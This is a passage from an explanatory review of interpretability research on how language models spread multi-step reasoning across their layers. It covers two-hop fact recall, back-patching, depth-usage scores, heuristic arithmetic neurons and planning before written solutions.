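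Training probably explains much of the rest. Ordinary text seldom requires a model to produce the result of a long calculation at once, because people usually write down the steps. Such text also contains far more than 20 relations, so examples can cover only a tiny share of the possible chains. In the experiments by Lin and by Deng and their colleagues, changes in training produced large gains with the number of layers fixed. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer language model with a penalty that pushed its blocks of layers to have similar weights, as if it were looped. Its accuracy on word problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, with no extra layers or loops.

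When a large model fails to solve a problem without written steps, its layers may still be capable of solving it with different training. If the model succeeds and memorisation and guessing can't explain the result, the success proves that its layers are sufficient.

Given the iGSM results, a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain the declines in GSM-Symbolic for models that write their steps. An eight-layer network could plan and write iGSM solutions with 21 operations almost perfectly, while Llama3-8b-instruct, with 32 layers, solved only 28.3% of the P2 problems, which take about eight to ten operations if the phone problem is typical. Depth could be the cause only if reading ordinary sentences used up most of those 32 layers. The model more likely had trouble working out what the sentences meant, a difficulty that iGSM largely removes by using the same few sentence patterns throughout.

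## Where in the network the steps are computed

A large model may fail a two-hop question because it runs out of layers, stores the facts in the wrong layers or never works through the chain. Researchers can't tell which from test scores, so they look for the intermediate results inside the network and change them to see whether the answer changes too.

### Reading and changing a network's vectors

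A transformer holds one vector for each token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Google's open model Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers, so a prompt of ten tokens produces 340 intermediate vectors, each with 2,560 numbers.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from one of these vectors, such as whether the answer depends on a certain quantity. If the probe works on new problems, the vector contains that information in some form. But a probe may learn to do part of the calculation itself, so careful studies compare it with a probe trained on a network with random weights.

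Other methods turn a vector into words. The logit lens takes a vector from a middle layer and applies the model's last step, which converts vectors into word probabilities. This gives the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. Patchscopes copies the vector into a second prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions, and has the model continue the text. If the model then describes John Lennon, the vector contained information about him.

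A value that researchers can read this way may still play no part in the model's answer. Patching tests this by replacing a vector in one run with one from another run or layer and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, it depends on something that differs between the two vectors. If it doesn't, the model may still hold the same information at another position.

### The two hops of a two-hop question

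Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, applied these methods to questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six open models. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer with part of the wording missing, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", because a memorised link would be enough to answer them. They then compared the questions each model got right with those it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly on its own.

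Patchscopes recovered the intermediate answer, John Lennon, from the last token of "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases. The final answer usually appeared in a higher layer, at the last token of the question. The table gives the average layer at which each answer first became readable.

| Model | Layers | Intermediate answer, question right | Intermediate answer, question wrong | Final answer, question right |
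|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

Biran and colleagues conclude that the intermediate answer tends to appear in later layers when models fail. This holds for four of the six models, but the difference reaches three layers only in LLaMA 3 8B, so the evidence is modest. The averages also exclude every question for which Patchscopes recovered nothing.

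The result for LLaMA 3 70B is a better test of the depth hypothesis. When this model got a question wrong, the intermediate answer was readable by layer 29 on average, with about 50 layers still to run. A simple shortage of layers therefore can't explain why the model failed to complete one more lookup.

### Facts in the wrong layers

A model can fail at the second hop because of where it stores the facts. If someone asks directly for John Lennon's spouse, his name is in the prompt and passes through every layer, so the model can answer. In the two-hop question, the model may identify Lennon only after the layers that link him to Yoko Ono have run, just as it may finish a subtraction too late for the layers that multiply. The remaining layers then can't supply the answer, however many there are.

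Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching. They recorded a vector from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. The earlier layers could then use a result that had not been computed when they first ran. For 32% to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

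This success rate is an upper limit on the share of failures caused by the order of the layers. A 32-layer model allows 496 combinations of a later and an earlier layer, and an 80-layer model allows 3,160. With so many attempts, some will produce the right answer by luck. Biran and colleagues chose the best combination for each question by checking the answers, and they note that the method is not yet a practical way to improve a model.

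Back-patching also gives the model more depth, because a vector moved from layer 20 to layer 5 passes through 15 layers a second time. A repair could therefore come from the extra computation or from access to facts in the earlier layers. Back-patching repaired 57% to 58% of LLaMA 3 70B's failures, and access to the facts is the more likely reason, because the model already had many layers left.

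The order of the layers is probably not the only obstacle. Balesni and colleagues trained the first of two invented facts into earlier layers than the second, and the model still could not combine them. In their 2026 survey, Pan and colleagues describe a different cause, in which the later layers sometimes promote the intermediate answer so strongly that it outranks the final one. The model then answers, for example, "John Lennon" instead of "Yoko Ono".

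The survey also describes a design change that made two-hop answers much more accurate by letting lower layers use information from higher layers at other positions. The modified transformer that Fan and colleagues tested on program statements had similar connections. A looped model can get the same benefit by running its layers again, which is why Subramani suspects that looping helps GPT-6 Astra with chains of recalled facts.

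### The same word in two places

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, show that a readable value can be misleading. They gave Gemma-3-4B prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and looked for the state and then its capital. The model answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities correctly and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. In most of its errors, it stopped after one hop, for example answering "Florida" for Tampa.

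The Jacobian lens, which is newer than the logit lens, accounts for how later layers usually transform a vector before the model produces a word. For the US questions, it revealed the state at the city's name from about layer 7, while the logit lens revealed it there only from about layer 22. Estimates of where a model completes a step therefore depend heavily on the method.

By layer 23, the Jacobian lens also decoded the state at the last token of the prompt, and at about layer 27 it decoded the capital there. To find out which copy of "Texas" mattered, Zahedi and colleagues removed the vector's Texas component and added a California component four times as large. When they made this edit at the word "Dallas" in layer 21, the model usually answered "Sacramento". Across 40 pairs of states, the edit produced the new state's capital 92% of the time. The same edit at the last token succeeded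 at most 8% of the time, and in the Dallas example it made the model answer "California".

The model therefore used the copy of "Texas" at the city's name to find the capital, and hardly used the copy at the last token. A picture of the readable words would show "Texas" in both places, but not which copy the model used. The timing suggests why longer chains are hard for this model. If the capital first appears at layer 27 of 34, a third hop that starts from it has only seven layers left.

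For cities outside the United States, the capital became readable in the same layer as the country, or an earlier one, in 77% of cases, which suggests a memorised link between city and capital. But when the researchers swapped the country at the city's name, the answer changed to the new country's capital in 98% of pairs. The strong edit may have overridden a memorised link, but the result shows that the order in which answers become readable does not reliably indicate how the model computes them.

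### Longer chains of facts

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the answers appeared in the expected order in Llama 3. The intermediate answer first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, at the name the question starts from, and the final answer at layer 10.1, at the last token. On four-hop questions the order was reversed, with the final answer appearing at layer 4.2 and the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6.

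If the result of the first lookup appears only after a span of four layers, the model can't have completed four dependent lookups within that span. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many plausible answers from the general wording of the question, and that later layers select among them. In GPT-J, corrupting early-layer vectors at the last few tokens affected answers more than corrupting the name at the start of the chain. In the stronger Llama 3, corrupting the name had the larger effect.

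Patchscopes can produce false matches in very early layers, and the researchers' filters may not remove all of them. A question counted only if the model answered every hop correctly, but the model could still have guessed the final answer by association. The reversal therefore doesn't establish how the models solved these questions, but it is a reason to doubt that every correct four-hop answer comes from a four-step chain. Greenblatt's questions link unrelated subjects, which makes them harder to answer by association, and the models of 2025 scored near chance on those with four hops.

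### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model works through a chain one step at a time, longer chains should make more use of its later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured e, the effect on the model's later computation. They then calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by this effect:

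depth score = Σ (l × eₗ) / Σ eₗ

Here l is the layer number. If only layers 20 and 40 mattered equally and no others mattered, the score would be 30. The score did not rise with the difficulty of MATH problems or with the number of hops in factual questions. The test therefore gave no evidence that the model relied more on later layers for harder problems, though it used only 20 examples at each level.

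The layers in the second half of the network mostly adjusted the probabilities of the next word. Skipping one of them at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers still mattered for the next word, but they made little use of one another's results.

Csordás and colleagues also compared Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. They found that the vectors in a layer of the small model best predicted those at the same relative depth in the large one. For example, the middle layer of one model corresponded to the middle layer of the other, as if the same computation were spread over more layers in the larger model.

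A model with L layers can chain an estimated L/c operations, where c is the number of layers each operation uses. If a model with twice as many layers also uses twice as many for each operation, L/c stays the same. More layers would then allow longer chains only if training changed how the model uses them.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found that larger Qwen 2.5 models used more layers than smaller ones but about the same share of their layers, and that the models did not use more layers on harder tasks. Models trained to write long chains of thought did not use more layers than the base models they came from. This supports the view that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 do better because they write more, not because they use more layers to compute each token.

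However, these averages could hide some use of depth. Both studies averaged over many answer tokens, and when an answer includes written steps, the depth hypothesis predicts that a harder problem needs more tokens rather than more layers per token.

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by requiring one-token answers. They gave models short family stories with two to ten links, ending in a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and used the logit lens to see at which layer the correct relation appeared. In some larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the relation began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference and did badly at every length.

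Low accuracy doesn't always mean that a model failed to compute the answer. In Phi-4-Reasoning, one of the larger models, the correct relation was readable in the middle layers for up to half of the ten-link stories, but the model answered only 10% of them correctly. It often produced a row of underscores instead, perhaps because the test did not use the prompt format from its training.

Training on the task changed how models used their layers. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, the correct relation appeared in later layers for longer chains, as expected if the models computed the answer step by step. These models did worse on stories longer than those in training. Models with only their attention parts retrained did well on up to 15 links, and the correct relation did not appear in later layers for longer chains. The longest stories are easier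 than their length suggests, though, because they contain many siblings, and adding another seldom changes the answer.

Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small models trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps, while a Llama model fine-tuned on the same kind of problem mostly did not. So transformers can learn to spread a chain of steps over their layers, but ordinary training seems to teach them this only to a limited extent. For the large models in these studies, how many steps they can chain probably depends more on how they use their layers than on how many they have.

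*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing middle and deep layers seriously impaired reasoning and text generation, while the early layers mattered most for retrieving information. The results varied with the task, the model and the measure of performance.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models answer single-operation prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models' arithmetic doesn't look much like the written method that children learn. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. The feedforward parts of layers 16 to 32 then produce the answer there, and probes could read it reliably only from layer 16 onwards.

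Within those layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's performance. A neuron here is an intermediate value that a feedforward part computes. Most of the important neurons follow simple rules. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to a certain range for the first number. Each rule slightly raises the probability of the right answer, 158, and together they usually make it the most probable.

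To test whether the model relies on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. This is stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because it shows that the neurons contribute to the answer.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a more orderly structure, in which separate groups of neurons produce the digits of a result in parallel. For the result 158, one group would produce the 1, another the 5 and another the 8. In both accounts, a model does much of a single calculation in parallel, so the number of steps in the written method is a poor guide to how many layers the calculation takes.

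Parallel rules work less well for a chain. To calculate 226 − 68 and then multiply by 3, the model needs the first result, 158, before it can apply the rules for multiplication. In Llama3-8B, the first result becomes readable after half the layers have run, and the model also does its arithmetic in the remaining layers. Nikankin and colleagues did not test chains, but their result suggests that this model may need many layers for one operation, even though it does most of the work in parallel.

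Csordás and colleagues studied a short multi-step calculation in Llama 3.1 8B. All the numbers remained important until about the middle of the network, and those for later steps did not remain important for longer than the others. A model that worked through the steps in order should use the later numbers in later layers. Llama seems instead to have gathered all the numbers and combined them at once, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that models treat a chain of additions and subtractions as one long sum.

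### Planning before the first written line

A model that writes out its steps still has to select which quantities to calculate. Ye and colleagues used probes to test how much of this selection their small networks had done before writing the first line of an iGSM solution. They stopped the text after the question, added the name of one quantity, and trained a probe to predict whether the answer depended on it. They left the network's weights unchanged except for a small adjustment to how the network represents input tokens.

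For a network trained on problems with up to 15 operations, the probe was correct for 99.8% of the quantities in 15-operation problems and 94.7% of those in 23-operation problems. A probe on a network with random weights did much worse, so the information came from the trained network. Other probes could read which quantities depended on which, even before the question appeared and even for quantities the answer did not need.

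The probe could also predict some of the networks' mistakes. Ye and colleagues replaced the questions in some problems with new ones, which made the networks include more unnecessary calculations. The probe had wrongly marked about half to five-sixths of these unnecessary quantities as needed, depending on the test, while its error rate across all quantities was roughly 10% or less. Many of these mistakes therefore came from the networks' plans rather than from errors made while writing the solutions.

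Ye and colleagues add the quantity's name after the question, so the network may work out whether the quantity is needed while it processes those extra tokens. The result shows that the network can do this without writing any steps, but it does not show that the network had a complete plan when the question ended.

In a 20-layer network, probes could identify the quantities closest to the question in the chain of dependencies from early layers, but needed higher layers to identify those further back. This is the most direct evidence that planning a written solution can use depth, and it explains why the four-layer networks did badly on long problems even when they wrote out every operation. A plan that overlooks a quantity can make a solution wrong even when every calculation is correct, as may have happened in many of Gemma2-9b-it's failures on P2.

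The same kind of probe could show where a model goes wrong in the phone problem. Before the model writes "25 − 10", its vectors should encode that the $0.5 price stops applying after 25 minutes. If a probe can't find this information in failed solutions, the model probably misread the clause or did not connect it to the price. If the information is there but the model writes "60 − 10" anyway, the failure comes later. In both cases, researchers would need to edit the vectors to confirm the cause.

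### Answers that appear before the reasoning

A model may already have worked out the answer before it writes its steps. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B 400 questions, told it to think step by step, and looked for its final answer in the vectors of the prompt. They counted an answer as readable if it was the top word in any layer at any token before the written reasoning began. The table gives the Jacobian lens results for the questions the model answered correctly.

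| Type of question | Number answered correctly | Answer readable before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 80 | 92% |
| Two facts | 44 | 43% |
| Deduction and tracking changes | 73 | 63% |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 61 | 5% |

For the first three types, a plausible wrong answer was the top word at most 5% of the time, so the lens was not just picking up the kind of word the question called for. For the ordering puzzles, a wrong answer was readable more often than the right one. The model seems to have solved these puzzles only as it wrote.

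The researchers did not edit these early answers, so the model may have ignored them and reached the same result through its written steps. None of the questions was an arithmetic word problem. Like the ordering puzzles, GSM-Symbolic problems require a model to combine several conditions, but the shorter ones may be easy enough to solve partly before it writes. The networks that Puduppully and colleagues trained on useless written steps could do this for iGSM problems with up to about seven operations.
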